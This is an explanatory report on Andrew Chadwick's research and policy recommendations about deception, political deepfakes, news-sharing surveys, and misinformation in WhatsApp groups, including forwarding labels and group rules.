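# Andrew Chadwick's policy recommendations on deepfakes, disinformation and platform regulation

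## Who Andrew Chadwick is and what problem he wants policy to solve

Andrew Chadwick is Professor of Political Communication at Loughborough University in England. He studies how people use digital media to deceive, why ordinary users share false claims, and what platforms, governments, educators and citizens could do about it. He and his colleagues have published recommendations on subjects including faked recordings of politicians and the labels WhatsApp attaches to forwarded messages. They also advised the British government and Parliament during the debate over the Online Safety Act, the 2023 law that places safety duties on online platforms.

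Much of this work came out of the Online Civic Culture Centre (O3C), which Chadwick led at Loughborough. He and his regular co-author Cristian Vaccari use "online civic culture" to mean the expectations, norms and incentives that shape how people behave online. O3C opened in February 2018 with university money and ran until February 2025, according to its *About Us* page. Loughborough University's *Professor Andrew Chadwick* page now lists his professorship but no directorship.

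The evidence on messaging apps comes mostly from one O3C study, the Everyday Misinformation Project, which ran from spring 2021 to 2024. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, funded it with a £347,000 grant, according to the Online Civic Culture Centre's *Research Projects* page. Chadwick was principal investigator and Vaccari, now at the University of Edinburgh, was co-investigator. Natalie-Anne Hall, Brendan Lawson and Portia Akolgo made up the rest of the team. Chadwick writes on his website that the team followed participants in three UK regions over time, gave them a customised smartphone app, and ran surveys and survey experiments.

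### The basic terms

False or misleading information is disinformation when the person spreading it knows it is false, and misinformation when they do not, so the same story can be both. In *Breaking Democracy*, a public lecture at Gresham College in London, Chadwick (2022) recalled a Russian state campaign of 2020 that recruited freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for, and planted false stories in left-wing Facebook groups in the United States and Britain. The organisers were spreading disinformation, while a journalist who believed the material was spreading misinformation.

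A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. In *Universities must lend their weight to combating AI disinformation*, Chadwick and Jennings (2024) cite several audio deepfakes from that year's elections: a canvassing call in a synthetic version of Joe Biden's voice, which disrupted the New Hampshire primary, and convincing fake recordings of the Labour politicians Sadiq Khan and Wes Streeting. Faked video, which most commentators had feared, was largely absent from the foreign influence operations around the 2024 British election. Chadwick and Jennings attribute this partly to the difficulty of producing it at the time.

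Personal messaging means private one-to-one and group chat on apps such as WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. A typical case is a family group in which a cousin posts a rumour about a vaccine. Chadwick points out in *Misinformation Rules!?* that more than 60% of British adults use WhatsApp regularly, more than use any public social media platform. WhatsApp protects its chats with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipients read a message. Its owner, Meta, therefore cannot see the cousin's rumour, check it or attach a correction, as it could with a public Facebook post. Only the other people in the chat, and design features that work without access to the content, can deal with the rumour.

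### Why deception is at the centre

The words "misinformation" and "disinformation" sort messages by what the sender knew, but leave open whether anybody believed them. Chadwick and his Loughborough colleague James Stanyer (2021) start from that gap in *Deception as a Bridging Concept in the Study of Disinformation*, published in the journal *Communication Theory* in an issue dated 2022. On their definition, deception has occurred when someone whom researchers can identify set out to mislead and, through some interaction, changed the target's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour in the way they intended. This excludes lies that nobody believes and honest mistakes, however many people believe them.

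Chadwick and Stanyer argue that earlier research had split these parts between two groups of scholars. Scholars of propaganda wrote in detail about messengers and messages but tended to infer the effect on audiences from the content. Scholars of misperceptions (beliefs that clear evidence and expert opinion do not support) measured the audience's biases closely but paid little attention to where the false claims came from or who gained from them. Chadwick and Stanyer argue that biases come from past social experience and that a deceiver can influence them over time.

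Chadwick's fullest British example is the promise of "40 new hospitals". Boris Johnson, then leader of the Conservative Party, made it repeatedly in the 2019 election campaign without adding that funding was in place for only six. Two years later, BBC journalists found a Department of Health document that told NHS trusts how to talk about the programme. The programme included new wings and major refurbishments as well as whole hospitals, but the document said each scheme "must always be referred to as a new hospital". The BBC wrote to every trust and counted three entirely new hospitals due by 2030, two of which were under construction before Johnson made the pledge. Because there was a real building programme, a fact-checker looking for an outright lie would have struggled to find one. The pledge was misleading because it stretched the definition of a new hospital, was ambiguous about money,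 and left out relevant facts.

It is a good example of technique, but less clearly an example of deception as Chadwick defines it. The guidance dates from August 2021, so it cannot establish what Johnson intended in 2019, and the lecture has no evidence on what voters came to believe. His treatment of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran fake social media accounts aimed at Americans, has a similar problem. Chadwick reports that 31 million US Facebook users shared its posts between 2015 and 2017, and he counts this as deception because sharing is a behavioural outcome. Yet elsewhere in their article, Chadwick and Stanyer say researchers must show that the attempt to deceive led people to adopt false beliefs. Evidence of sharing does not meet this stricter standard. They concede that studies demonstrating how and how far deception works online are "still difficult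 to find".

The lecture describes four other varieties of deception besides rhetorical manoeuvres of the hospital kind:

- Wilful ignorance, in which people in power avoid evidence so that they can later plead they did not know. Chadwick's case is Walther Funk, the president of the Nazi state bank, who handled gold taken from the teeth of death-camp victims and denied knowing its origin.
- Manipulation of social identity, in which leaders exaggerate the threat from some other group, relying on people's tendency to reject information that contradicts the groups they value.
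- Repetition. A familiar claim is easier to process, and people are less likely to scrutinise what they process easily. Repeated exposure also weakens people's scruples about sharing a claim, even one they recognise as false.
- Faked credibility, through invented accounts, purchased popularity or a borrowed name. In an experiment by Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025), in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, users responded to false WhatsApp messages credited to BBC News much as they did to true ones.

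People don't have to be especially gullible to be deceived. Psychologists have found that most people assume others are honest. This is sensible, because most people are honest most of the time, but it leaves nearly everyone open to a determined liar. Victims also have reason to keep quiet, because admitting they were fooled lowers their status. Chadwick and Stanyer add that trusting people tend to be more alert to signs of untrustworthiness, because they deal with more people and get more practice, while socially isolated people are at greater risk in the long run. This finding ought to worry anyone designing a campaign to make people more suspicious.

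Focusing on deception rather than false content changes what officials should look for. They would ask who is behind a claim and who pays for it, which would extend their scrutiny to covertly funded think tanks and fake grassroots campaigns. They would examine methods, including those that use only true statements, and check whether anyone was misled before treating a large volume of falsehood as a large harm. A regulator who had to prove both intent and effect in every case would seldom act, but Chadwick does not propose the definition as a legal test.

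### Three threats to online civic culture

In *News Sharing on UK Social Media*, the survey report that began O3C's series of public reports in May 2019, Chadwick and Vaccari name three threats to online civic culture. Some people spread falsehoods deliberately, others spread them inadvertently, and some act in ways that make people doubt whether anyone can agree on the truth. Chadwick and Vaccari regard the third threat as the most damaging.

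Their ranking makes sense because a false belief is easier to correct than a general doubt. A person who believes a false claim about a vaccine may still change their mind when a doctor or a friend produces better evidence. Correction doesn't work on a person who has decided that nobody can settle such matters. Chadwick calls this condition a "culture of indeterminacy". In the Gresham lecture he traces it to conduct such as Donald Trump's false claims of fraud after the 2020 presidential election. He argues that it erodes trust in institutions and spreads cynicism. People who are unsure of public facts may retreat into private life, as dissidents in Communist Eastern Europe complained. Illiberal politicians can then offer order and certainty, and leaders can mislead more easily by saying that little can be trusted anyway. Chadwick quotes the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who thought that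 constant lying produces a public in which "nobody believes anything any longer".

Chadwick supports this in the lecture with history and argument, so he words it cautiously, often using "can" and "might". The deepfake experiment he and Vaccari published in 2020 comes closest to testing this directly, since it measured uncertainty as well as deception.

Chadwick recognises that if general doubt is the worst outcome, loud warnings about disinformation can add to the damage. News coverage of Russian interference, he says, probably reached more people than the interference deceived, and may have persuaded some of them that elections cannot be trusted. Chadwick and Jennings think the talk of "first deepfake elections" in early 2024 encouraged fatalism. They object just as much to the "nothing to see here" mood that followed the British vote, even though Australian journalists had exposed a coordinated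 foreign operation on Facebook in the campaign's last weekend. The operation used AI-generated images of asylum seekers massing on the British coast.

### What the Gresham lecture proposes

Chadwick ends the lecture with nine "principles for the fightback", each a sentence or two long. In the most concrete, he proposes a national data repository of social media take-downs and "other identified attempts to deceive", which would be established in law and open to scrutiny. Scholars could use it to trace false claims back to the people who launched them, which would address the weakness he and Stanyer found in the research. He does not say who would run it or what platforms would have to hand over.

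Chadwick also proposes "nuanced legal frameworks" for retrospective public inquiries, with future inquiries into the Covid pandemic in mind. This fits his account of wilful ignorance, in which bureaucracies divide tasks so finely that responsibility is hard to locate. He asks for independent funding of investigative journalism and fact-checking, and for independent academic research on terms that platforms, media organisations and governments do not dictate. O3C lists no platform among its own funders.

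Other principles concern the public. Chadwick wants people to understand how changes in the media have changed deception and to be equipped to challenge it in their everyday social lives, without relying only on "quick technological fixes". He held this view before the Everyday Misinformation Project had collected any data, saying in the Online Civic Culture Centre's announcement *Leverhulme Trust Funds Major New O3C Project* that digital literacies "should be based in the contexts of peoples' everyday interactions". The idea was a premise of the fieldwork, so one should be a little careful about treating it as a result.

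The remaining principles are closer to attitudes than to measures, and a government could accept them all without knowing what to legislate. He asks for recognition that platforms' business models are often ill-suited to combating deception, but doesn't say what should replace them. He also wants opportunities to challenge the idea that winning in politics requires deceiving people. To avoid moral panics, he wants efforts to concentrate on reducing deception and not merely on the existence of poor-quality information.

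### Whose views the documents record

The recommendations appear in three kinds of document, and they differ in how much one can pin on Chadwick himself.

The pieces Chadwick wrote alone are the most reliable guide to his opinions. On his publications page, he lists the Gresham lecture among these, along with a January 2022 article for *The Conversation* whose title is a call for technology companies to remove harmful Covid content and "not tweak their algorithms". In the lecture he thanks Stanyer, Vaccari and two current or former doctoral students for influencing his thinking, but the positions are his.

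Co-authored reports and papers are the largest group and contain most of the detailed advice. Chadwick put his name to them, so it is fair to say that he endorses their recommendations, but not that he thought of them. Hall is the first author of both WhatsApp reports, from 2023 and 2024, and the author lists don't show who proposed which design principle or who gave way in a disagreement. Some texts are hard to classify as Chadwick's own view or the team's. In *Misinformation on Personal Messaging*, a post on his own website announcing the 2024 report, he writes that "Meta can do better", but he also uses "we" when thanking the funder and appears to speak for the team.

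Notes of expert meetings provide the least basis for attributing a view to Chadwick. The main example is *Deepfakes and media literacy* (2025), the Government Office for Science's summary of a roundtable held on 22 March 2024 under Tom Crick, chief scientific adviser at the Department for Culture, Media and Sport. Chadwick was one of 14 people present. The notes give the participants' "combined views" and attribute no point to any individual. Loughborough's online repository lists all 14 as authors (Crick, Chadwick and colleagues, 2025), but Chadwick's own publications page credits the Government Office for Science.

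The roundtable notes report no clear evidence that misinformation or disinformation significantly affects how people vote, or that deepfakes seriously threaten the integrity of elections. These statements cannot be assumed to be Chadwick's own views. His research clearly informed the discussion, since the notes cite the 2020 deepfake experiment on uncertainty and trust and the 2024 WhatsApp report on users' poor understanding of message tags. But when he and Jennings wrote about the 2024 elections nine months after the roundtable, they gave more weight to the serious cases that had come to light and to the need for regulators to be ready for the next ones.

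## The deepfake experiment and the surveys of social media users

Chadwick and Vaccari rank general doubt about the truth as the worst of their three threats to online civic culture. They tried to measure this doubt in an experiment published in the journal *Social Media + Society* in February 2020. The experiment tested whether a political deepfake makes viewers believe something false or leaves them unsure, and whether unsure viewers then trust the news on social media less.

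### What viewers of the fake Obama believed

Vaccari and Chadwick used a deepfake that millions of people had already seen. In April 2018 BuzzFeed released a video in which Barack Obama appears to call Donald Trump "a total and complete dipshit". Halfway through, the screen splits to show the comedian Jordan Peele supplying the voice, while AI matches Obama's face to his. BuzzFeed meant the video as a warning about fakes, but without the second half, viewers aren't told that it is fake. Someone in India had just made a similar edit, cutting the ending from a Pakistani film about child safety and leaving what looked like security-camera footage of a kidnapping. After it spread on WhatsApp, mobs killed at least nine people.

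Chadwick (2020) explains in *New article* that the experiment came at the end of an online survey, with a sample of 2,005 people that resembled the UK adult population. The polling company Opinium ran the survey free of charge. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the video, chosen at random, and then said whether Obama had ever called Trump by that word. Vaccari and Chadwick counted "yes" as deception and "I don't know" as uncertainty. They asked about the least believable line in the video to make the test hard.

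| Version shown | Viewers | Yes (deceived) | Don't know (uncertain) | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds, insult only | 653 | 14.9% | 35.1% | 50.0% |
| 26 seconds, no reveal | 683 | 16.4% | 36.9% | 46.7% |
| Full video with reveal | 669 | 16.9% | 27.5% | 55.6% |

The deceptive clips fooled about as many people as the full video did, and the small differences in the "yes" column are well within what chance would produce. But the clips left more people unsure, an average of 36%, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video with the reveal.

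Vaccari and Chadwick also asked respondents, before and after the video, how much they trusted political news on social media. In their analysis, watching a deceptive clip instead of the full video raised the probability of answering "I don't know" by 0.085. Respondents who gave that answer then scored 0.175 lower on trust than the rest, adjusting for their initial trust. Multiplying the two figures gives a fall in trust of about 0.015, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.007 to 0.026. The effect is statistically significant but tiny compared with average trust scores of about 0.7.

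The effect on trust is also easy to overstate. Vaccari and Chadwick report in a footnote that average trust in social media news after the video was 0.673 among people who saw the 4-second deceptive clip, 0.711 for the 26-second deceptive clip and 0.707 for the full video, which exposed the trick, with no significant difference between the groups. They found a reduction in trust only as an indirect effect, through uncertainty.

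Researchers can legitimately look for an indirect effect of this kind, but inferring one requires a stronger assumption than the result on uncertainty does. Respondents were randomly assigned to videos but not to feeling unsure, so people who say "I don't know" may differ from others in ways that also make them less trusting. Uncertainty was unrelated to how much respondents had trusted the news beforehand, which rules out the most obvious difference but not all others.

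### The limits of one video

Every group in the experiment watched an Obama video, so we can't tell how many people would have answered "yes" without seeing one. Nearly 17% of those who had watched Peele do the impression still said yes. Many of them were presumably guessing what Obama might have called Trump in private. The word "ever" in the question also encourages a cautious "I don't know". Vaccari and Chadwick accept this, but point out that it should increase uncertainty equally in all three groups. The 8.5-point gap therefore remains, but it is between people who saw the fake and people who saw the same fake debunked. It could equally be described as the reveal reducing uncertainty or the deepfake creating it.

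The failure to find deception should not reassure anyone about current video. Obama was known for his composure, so the insult was out of character. Hameleers, van der Meer and Dobber found in 2024 that people tend to doubt a deepfake when its words don't match the politician's known positions, so a more plausible lie might have deceived more people. The 26-second clip also opens with the fake Obama warning that enemies can make anyone appear to say anything. The video needed a skilled impressionist for the voice, whereas the fake Biden call of 2024 used a synthetic voice.

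Respondents also watched alone, within a questionnaire, without friends' comments or journalists' debunking. Research on real comment threads captures reactions that a survey question can miss. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the Sudan case, sorts comments on tweeted footage as trusting, distrusting, irrelevant or "indifferent", the last for people who don't care whether the footage is real. The Obama question had no answer for such people, who arguably resemble the cynics Chadwick fears more than unsure respondents do.

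### What Vaccari and Chadwick recommended

Vaccari and Chadwick give little advice in the journal article. They hope that companies developing synthetic media will also use AI to detect political deepfakes, and they want journalists to think carefully about whether and how to alert the public to a fake. They are more specific about why the usual remedies may not work well. Fact-checkers and media literacy campaigners have mostly assumed that a politician really said the words, and that the public needs help judging whether they are true. Now a fact-checker must first establish that the politician said them, and a real video is hard to authenticate when deepfakes draw on genuine footage.

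They addressed policymakers more directly in a May 2020 article for the *Washington Post*, whose text appears in Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*. They suggest that, besides limiting the spread of deepfakes, policymakers "may wish to take active measures" to raise people's trust in good-quality information, but they do not name any. They reason that fabricated content leads to uncertainty, then distrust, then cynicism, and that cynical people take less care over what they share. The experiment covered this chain only as far as distrust.

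Chadwick later complained that the *Post*'s editors had changed the headline just before publication and that it "somewhat misrepresents our findings". He does not say what was wrong with it, but the headline on Good Authority refers to trust in "all news media", and the experiment measured only trust in news on social media. The difference matters for the recommendation because governments could hardly send people to the BBC for protection if deepfakes damaged trust in the BBC as much as trust in Facebook posts.

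### Who shares false news and who objects

O3C's first public survey examined careless sharing, the last link in that chain. Chadwick and Vaccari report in *New O3C Survey Report* that Opinium questioned 2,005 people between 5 and 16 July 2018. The experiment had the same pollster and sample size and overlapped in subject matter, which suggests that the Obama clips came at the end of this questionnaire. If so, the survey and the experiment drew on the same people and do not corroborate each other.

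More than half of British social media users (57.7%) said they had come across news in the past month that they thought was not fully accurate. The figure relies on respondents' own judgment, so it includes any who wrongly doubted a true story. Vaccari, Chadwick and their colleague Johannes Kaiser left out this qualification when they quoted the figure in a later article, writing that 57.7% "saw inaccurate news".

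Among people who share news, 42.8% admitted to having shared something inaccurate, and 17.3% had shared news they thought at the time was made up. Only 31% of social media users share news at least once a month, so these figures represent about 13% and 5% of all users. Among sharers, 18.7%, or roughly 6% of all users, said that upsetting other people was an important motive.

Some people share false stories to mock them or warn others, rather than to spread them. In *The Amplification of Exaggerated and False News on Social Media* (2025, first published online in 2022), Chadwick, Vaccari and Kaiser set out to isolate people who mean to spread such stories. They found that a tenth of UK social media users regularly share them with that intent.

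Chadwick and Vaccari also asked about social correction, in which users tell one another that something they shared is false. Of those who had shared inaccurate or made-up news, 26.4% said nobody had corrected them, so almost three quarters had been corrected. Chadwick and Vaccari see grounds for optimism here "if we see this particular glass as half full". They are more pessimistic about made-up news, because only 8.5% of users had reprimanded anyone for sharing it.

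That last figure looks better considering that it is a share of all users. More people said they had told someone off for sharing invented news than the roughly 5% who admitted sharing it. The comparison calls for caution, since people are probably readier to report a good deed than a bad one, and hundreds may read a single post without objecting. The survey also counted people rather than posts, so someone who shared ten false stories and drew one complaint appears as corrected, whether or not the complaint changed their mind.

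Correction also varied with political views. Conservative supporters and people with right-wing views were more likely to share inaccurate news and to be reprimanded for it, while Labour supporters and people with left-wing views were more likely to notice inaccurate news and to correct others. Corrections may have reached the people who most needed them, or left-wing users may have been quicker to object to opponents than to friends. A survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because the users were reacting to different stories.

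### Blocking instead of correcting

An experiment can isolate the effect of who shares a story by keeping the story the same and changing only the sharer. Kaiser, Vaccari and Chadwick (2022), in *Partisan Blocking*, used this method to study blocking and unfollowing, which are harsher responses than correction. They recruited 968 social media users in Germany in October 2020 and asked each to think of a left-wing or right-wing friend. The friend's first name then appeared on a mocked-up post containing a political falsehood. One version claimed that the government planned to let landlords raise rents for new tenants by up to 50%, while a more plausible version claimed that an expert committee had proposed 12%.

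Left-wing participants were more willing to block a right-wing friend than a left-wing friend who had shared the same falsehood, while right-wing participants treated both alike. Left-wing participants were as lenient towards their own side as right-wing participants were towards theirs, so the difference was not because they were generally stricter about accuracy. Participants found the post about equally credible whoever shared it, although Kaiser and colleagues had expected people to excuse like-minded friends because a claim seems more believable coming from them.

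The effect is statistically moderate but small in practice. Even the largest differences were about one point on a six-point scale, from almost no intention of blocking to a slight one, and nobody actually blocked anyone. Most participants also chose friends who supported the most extreme party on the relevant side of the German parliament, Die Linke on the left or the AfD on the right. The asymmetry may partly reflect how left-wing Germans feel about AfD voters in particular, and British Labour supporters may not feel the same way about Conservatives.

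A bigger difficulty is that no participant saw a friend share something true. Kaiser and colleagues think it unlikely that people routinely block friends over political news in general, and note that implausible falsehoods provoked more blocking than plausible ones. But evidence from real behaviour suggests that partisanship alone can be enough to make people block someone. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* describes two field experiments in which bots posing as Democrats or Republicans followed Twitter users. In one, users were 12 times as likely to block a bot from the other party as one from their own. The bots were strangers rather than friends, but users blocked them without seeing them share any misinformation.

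The remedy depends on why people block. If falsehoods trigger the blocking, Kaiser and colleagues suggest telling sharers that they risk losing friends, or adjusting algorithms so that false posts reach fewer people. If partisanship triggers it, remedies need to reach the blockers, who may not realise how one-sided they are. Media literacy programmes could explain how small decisions to block add up and reshape a network over time. The Twitter results favour this second approach.

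All this weakens the case for blocking as a defence against misinformation. Vaccari told Nieman Lab (2022) that partisan blocking may remove misinformation, "but it also gets rid of alternate views". Such blocking also has little effect on people who spread falsehoods to like-minded friends. Correcting someone at least keeps the two people in contact, though neither the survey nor the German experiment tested whether it works better than blocking.

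### Telling true from false in the 2019 election

Correction also depends on the person making it being right. *The Campaign Disinformation Divide* (Vaccari, Chadwick and Kaiser, 2023) examined who could tell true from false during the 2019 British general election. Across two surveys, the researchers showed headlines to 4,018 respondents and asked how accurate each one was. Of the 24 headlines, 16 were falsehoods that fact-checkers had debunked during the campaign, four were falsehoods the researchers had invented, and four were true.

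People who relied more on professional news organisations for campaign news were better at telling true headlines from false ones, while those who relied more on social media were worse at it. The heaviest users of social media for news rated false headlines as highly as true ones. Where people got their news had much less to do with their willingness to share headlines. People were more willing to share headlines they believed, and this effect was stronger for false headlines than for true ones.

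Chadwick, in *New Study—The Campaign Disinformation Divide*, stresses that the mix of sources matters and notes two exceptions. When the researchers examined outlets individually, reading tabloids was associated with worse judgement and using Twitter with better judgement. *The Campaign Disinformation Divide* explains the Twitter result by suggesting that Twitter attracted people who were more interested in public affairs and better at spotting falsehoods. But the same explanation could account for much of the main finding. People who follow politics closely may both choose the BBC and recognise a false headline, without having learned to do so from the BBC. The researchers controlled for education and likelihood of voting, but had no standard measure of political interest, political knowledge or digital literacy. They state that their results cannot demonstrate cause.

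They nevertheless conclude that policies to "bolster professional news organizations" will be as important as stronger measures against online disinformation. This is somewhat more specific than the advice in the *Washington Post* article, although they don't say whether they mean subsidies, regulation or something else. The tabloid result is a reason to be selective about which organisations to bolster. The findings are awkward for social correction, because the people who get most of their news from social media have the most opportunity to correct others there but seem least equipped to do it.

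### Does literacy training make people doubt real images?

Media literacy (the ability to find, judge and use media content) is central to Chadwick's advice because he wants citizens to be able to challenge deception themselves. The main objection is that people who learn to look for fakes may start doubting genuine material too, which is similar to his own worry about loud warnings.

Evidence supports the objection. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, cite earlier research in which tips for spotting deepfake images helped people recognise fakes but made them worse at recognising real photographs. Research on tips for detecting synthetic faces found the same problem.

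Their own experiment is the best evidence that training need not spread doubt about real images. They randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of five short lessons: a written list of common errors in deepfake images, the same list with pictures, a game, practice with feedback, or an explanation of how AI generates images. Participants then judged 15 images as real or fake. The lessons improved recognition of deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in real images. Training has to be tested on real images as well as fake ones before anyone can claim that it doesn't spread doubt.

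The Obama experiment is weaker evidence on this point, although Vaccari and Chadwick take some encouragement from it. The full video left fewer people uncertain than the deceptive clips did, but it deceived just as many. It also revealed that the clip respondents had to judge was fake, which is easier than preparing people for a fake they have never seen. Lower trust is not always harmful. Vaccari and Chadwick acknowledge that uncertain viewers may have become healthily sceptical instead of cynical, and their trust question could not distinguish the two. Geissler and colleagues were right to measure belief in both true and false posts, because learning to doubt only the false ones does no harm.

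Their result applies to still images and to people who knew they were taking a test. Few people look that closely in ordinary use. In an earlier experiment that Geissler and colleagues cite, only 2% of participants used a systematic strategy, such as zooming in, without being prompted. Lessons based on inconsistent lighting or odd anatomy will also become less useful as image generators stop making those mistakes. Checking where a picture came from, for instance with a reverse image search, should remain useful for longer, but Geissler and colleagues consider it too slow and demanding for everyday use. Most people will need someone else to do that checking, which is a better argument for supporting professional journalism than any result of the Obama experiment.

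## Interviews and surveys on misinformation in private messaging

Professional fact-checkers cannot reach private chats because end-to-end encryption hides the messages from them and from WhatsApp itself. Forwarded messages add to the difficulty because they arrive without the original sender's name or the original date. Chadwick's team at O3C therefore studied two other defences, WhatsApp's automatic labels and what people in a chat say to one another.

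### How the team gathered its evidence

The team interviewed 102 people in London, the East Midlands and the North East of England, beginning in 2021. Opinium recruited them to roughly reflect the UK's mix of age, gender, ethnicity, education and digital skills. *Beyond Quick Fixes* (Hall, Lawson and colleagues, 2023) reports that 80 people took part in a second round. Between interviews, participants could upload messages they had seen or shared, and the interviewers then asked about some of these messages.

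WhatsApp has no public archive, so interviews are one of the few ways to learn what happens there. They depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and 102 interviews cannot show how common anything is in the population. Lawson acknowledged this in Loughborough University's announcement of the 2023 report, calling the findings exploratory. In September 2023 the team asked a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people a question about the labels.

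### What people think "forwarded" means

WhatsApp marks a message "forwarded" when someone sends it on from another chat, and "forwarded many times" when it has passed through a long chain of chats. According to Meta, the labels show recipients that the original source is unknown and prompt them to reconsider whether the message is accurate.

Some interviewees read WhatsApp's forwarding labels as a warning, mainly those who knew why WhatsApp had introduced them. Others received so many forwarded jokes that they took "forwarded" to mean a viral joke, and dismissed the message without asking whether it was true. A smaller group thought that a message forwarded many times must be important or useful. The rest had not noticed the labels or saw no particular meaning in them.

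In the Online Civic Culture Centre's *Research Update* (2024), Hall, Chadwick and three colleagues report from the survey that only about 10% of messaging users understood the labels as the warning Meta intended. About half did not recall seeing the labels, did not know what they meant or were unsure. The most common misreading was that they marked viral entertainment, such as jokes and videos. Around 10% thought they marked accurate, trustworthy, useful or relevant content.

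Younger people were more likely to misread the labels, while older people and those with less formal education were less likely to know them. People who trusted what they saw on messaging apps misread them more often, as did people active in large groups of friends or workmates, where a rumour reaches many people at once.

The 10% figure is a harsh measure of understanding. The survey asked what the labels "indicate that the message potentially contains", but the labels describe how a message arrived. Someone who answered "jokes" because most of the forwarded messages they receive are jokes gave a sensible answer, and may have understood that the message came from elsewhere. The survey also did not measure what people do after seeing a label. Someone who ignores all forwarded messages because they see them as tiresome jokes won't pass on a false rumour that arrives the same way.

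### Five principles for better warnings

Hall and colleagues drew five design principles from the interviews, and the 2024 update repeated them. All five are compatible with encryption.

Labels should not rely on description alone. The word "forwarded" describes what the sender did but doesn't explain why it matters, and most people in the survey did not work that out. A more explicit label might read, "Forwarded many times. WhatsApp cannot check this message, so look it up before you share it." Because WhatsApp cannot see the content, it would have to put the same words on a false cancer cure and a genuine flood warning. Such a label could therefore make people doubt accurate messages too, a side effect researchers have found with some tips for spotting deepfakes.

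Hall and colleagues recommend user friction, a design feature that makes people stop before reading or sharing something, because many people overlook a small grey label. WhatsApp could, for example, ask "Do you know where this came from?" when someone tries to pass on a message that others have already forwarded many times. The app could do this using only its own forwarding count.

The interviewees who read the labels as intended were those who knew the story behind them, so Hall and colleagues want platforms to publicise the labels' purpose in the media. A short television advertisement could show a forwarded rumour spreading through a family and explain the label on it. However, the interviewees who knew the story may follow the news more closely than others, so an advertisement might do less for everyone else.

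Labels and prompts should take account of context. A "forwarded" label means little to people who think they seldom receive forwarded messages, and people in a jokey group take it as a sign that the message is a joke. WhatsApp has a record of how many people are in a chat, so it could show a stronger prompt to someone forwarding a message to 50 neighbours than to someone sending it to a spouse.

Even if everyone understood a label, recipients would still have to decide whether to say anything. Hall and colleagues want platforms' technical features to be combined with efforts to help people challenge misinformation together. Their most developed example is the group rules that some interviewees had adopted.

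The interviews and the survey tested how people understand the existing labels but did not test any replacement, so all five principles are inferences. The call for clearer wording follows most directly from the findings. The case for friction is weaker because people who overlook a label might also tap through a pop-up without thinking, as they do with cookie notices. An experiment could settle much of this by showing people true and false messages with the old label, a new one or a pop-up, and comparing what they believe and share.

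Hall and colleagues also argue that Meta kept the labels vague to encourage sharing and to avoid linking its brand with misinformation. This is plausible, but interviews with users cannot establish a company's motives. Chadwick's own comment was milder. In Loughborough University's *Serious doubts raised over WhatsApp’s misinformation strategy* (2024), he said that platforms "have some work to do to show they are serious" about tackling misinformation.

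WhatsApp still used the same two labels when the team published its update in February 2024. Chadwick lists no later O3C report on them, so the team has not assessed any change WhatsApp may have made since.

### Why people say nothing

Bella, as the researchers call her, is a mother in her early thirties who belongs to a WhatsApp group of about 30 parents from her children's primary school. When one parent posted something strongly anti-vaccine, it "was just met with radio silence," she told the interviewer, and the conversation moved on. Bella was enthusiastic about getting vaccinated and described her silence as cowardly. But she didn't know what most of the others thought, and doubted that she knew enough to argue with another parent in front of the group.

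In *Covid Vaccines and Online Personal Messaging*, Chadwick, Vaccari and Hall (2022) attribute such silences to a norm of avoiding conflict. In a large group, people fear looking like troublemakers and getting their facts wrong. Among family and close friends, they worry more about the relationship. Julia, a Londoner in her forties, set up a chat for her child's birthday party and added a friend, who used it to urge the other guests not to get vaccinated. Everyone ignored the friend and went on discussing the time of the party and whether to bring wine. Julia said ignoring such messages was easier on WhatsApp than in person, because she could leave them unanswered until the subject had cooled.

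Other interviewees did not think it was their job to correct people. Richard, in his fifties, blamed politicians and the media for what his colleagues believed about vaccines, and saw little point in competing with them. Jenny, a retired woman whose nieces and nephews kept posting 5G conspiracy theories in the family group, had stopped reading many of their links. She knew roughly what they contained because the same claims kept coming back.

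Chadwick and colleagues argue that the rest of the group may take silence about a false claim as acceptance and feel freer to pass it on. Some people move to a smaller chat to find out what others think, but this often leaves the original post unanswered. Open confrontation can also fail. One man told a friend who believed that Covid vaccines contained microchips that he was out of his mind. The friend broke off the conversation. The two still message each other but no longer discuss vaccines.

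The 2022 report therefore recommends "person-focused, not content-focused" measures. Public health campaigns would teach people how to raise a doubt with someone they care about, as well as giving them facts to quote. People could agree on a reply in a small chat, then return to the larger group together so that nobody has to object alone. Chadwick and the same two co-authors extended the argument beyond vaccines in a 2024 article in *Digital Journalism*. One of its interviewees had done something close to what they advise when a friend shared a false claim about Brexit. She and several others compared notes privately, then answered him in the group with links to news reports.

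The interviews are good evidence of why people hold back, but not of how often they do. Patrícia Rossini and colleagues found that people in Brazil were more likely to correct others on WhatsApp than on public platforms, perhaps because they felt safer among people they knew. Chadwick and colleagues also cite their own earlier survey, in which people in the UK used messaging to encourage vaccination much more often than to discourage it. A campaign that led families to avoid discussing vaccines could therefore suppress more good advice than bad.

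### Group rules

Some interviewees belonged to chats with rules about what members could post, intended at least partly to keep misinformation out. These rules allowed them to object without starting a quarrel. Chadwick, Hall and Vaccari examined such rules in an article published online in 2023 and in a 2025 issue of *New Media & Society*, using interviews with the 33 participants who had talked about rules or rulemaking.

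The rules, which varied in formality, came from users rather than WhatsApp. The natural time to set one is at the group's creation, which Chadwick calls a "founding moment" in *New Study: Misinformation Rules!?*, but members may also agree on one later, after a troublesome post. He thinks discussing a rule is valuable in itself because it makes people consider how they want to treat information. In large groups of neighbours or workmates, a rule can also spare members repeated confrontations.

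In Bella's school group, for example, the parent who created it could have posted a rule at the start of term that anyone making a claim about health must include a link to the NHS or the school. When the anti-vaccine message arrived, Bella could have asked for the link without needing to know the evidence on vaccine safety or call another mother a liar. The correction would have been less personal because the rule applied to everybody, including people whose claims she agreed with.

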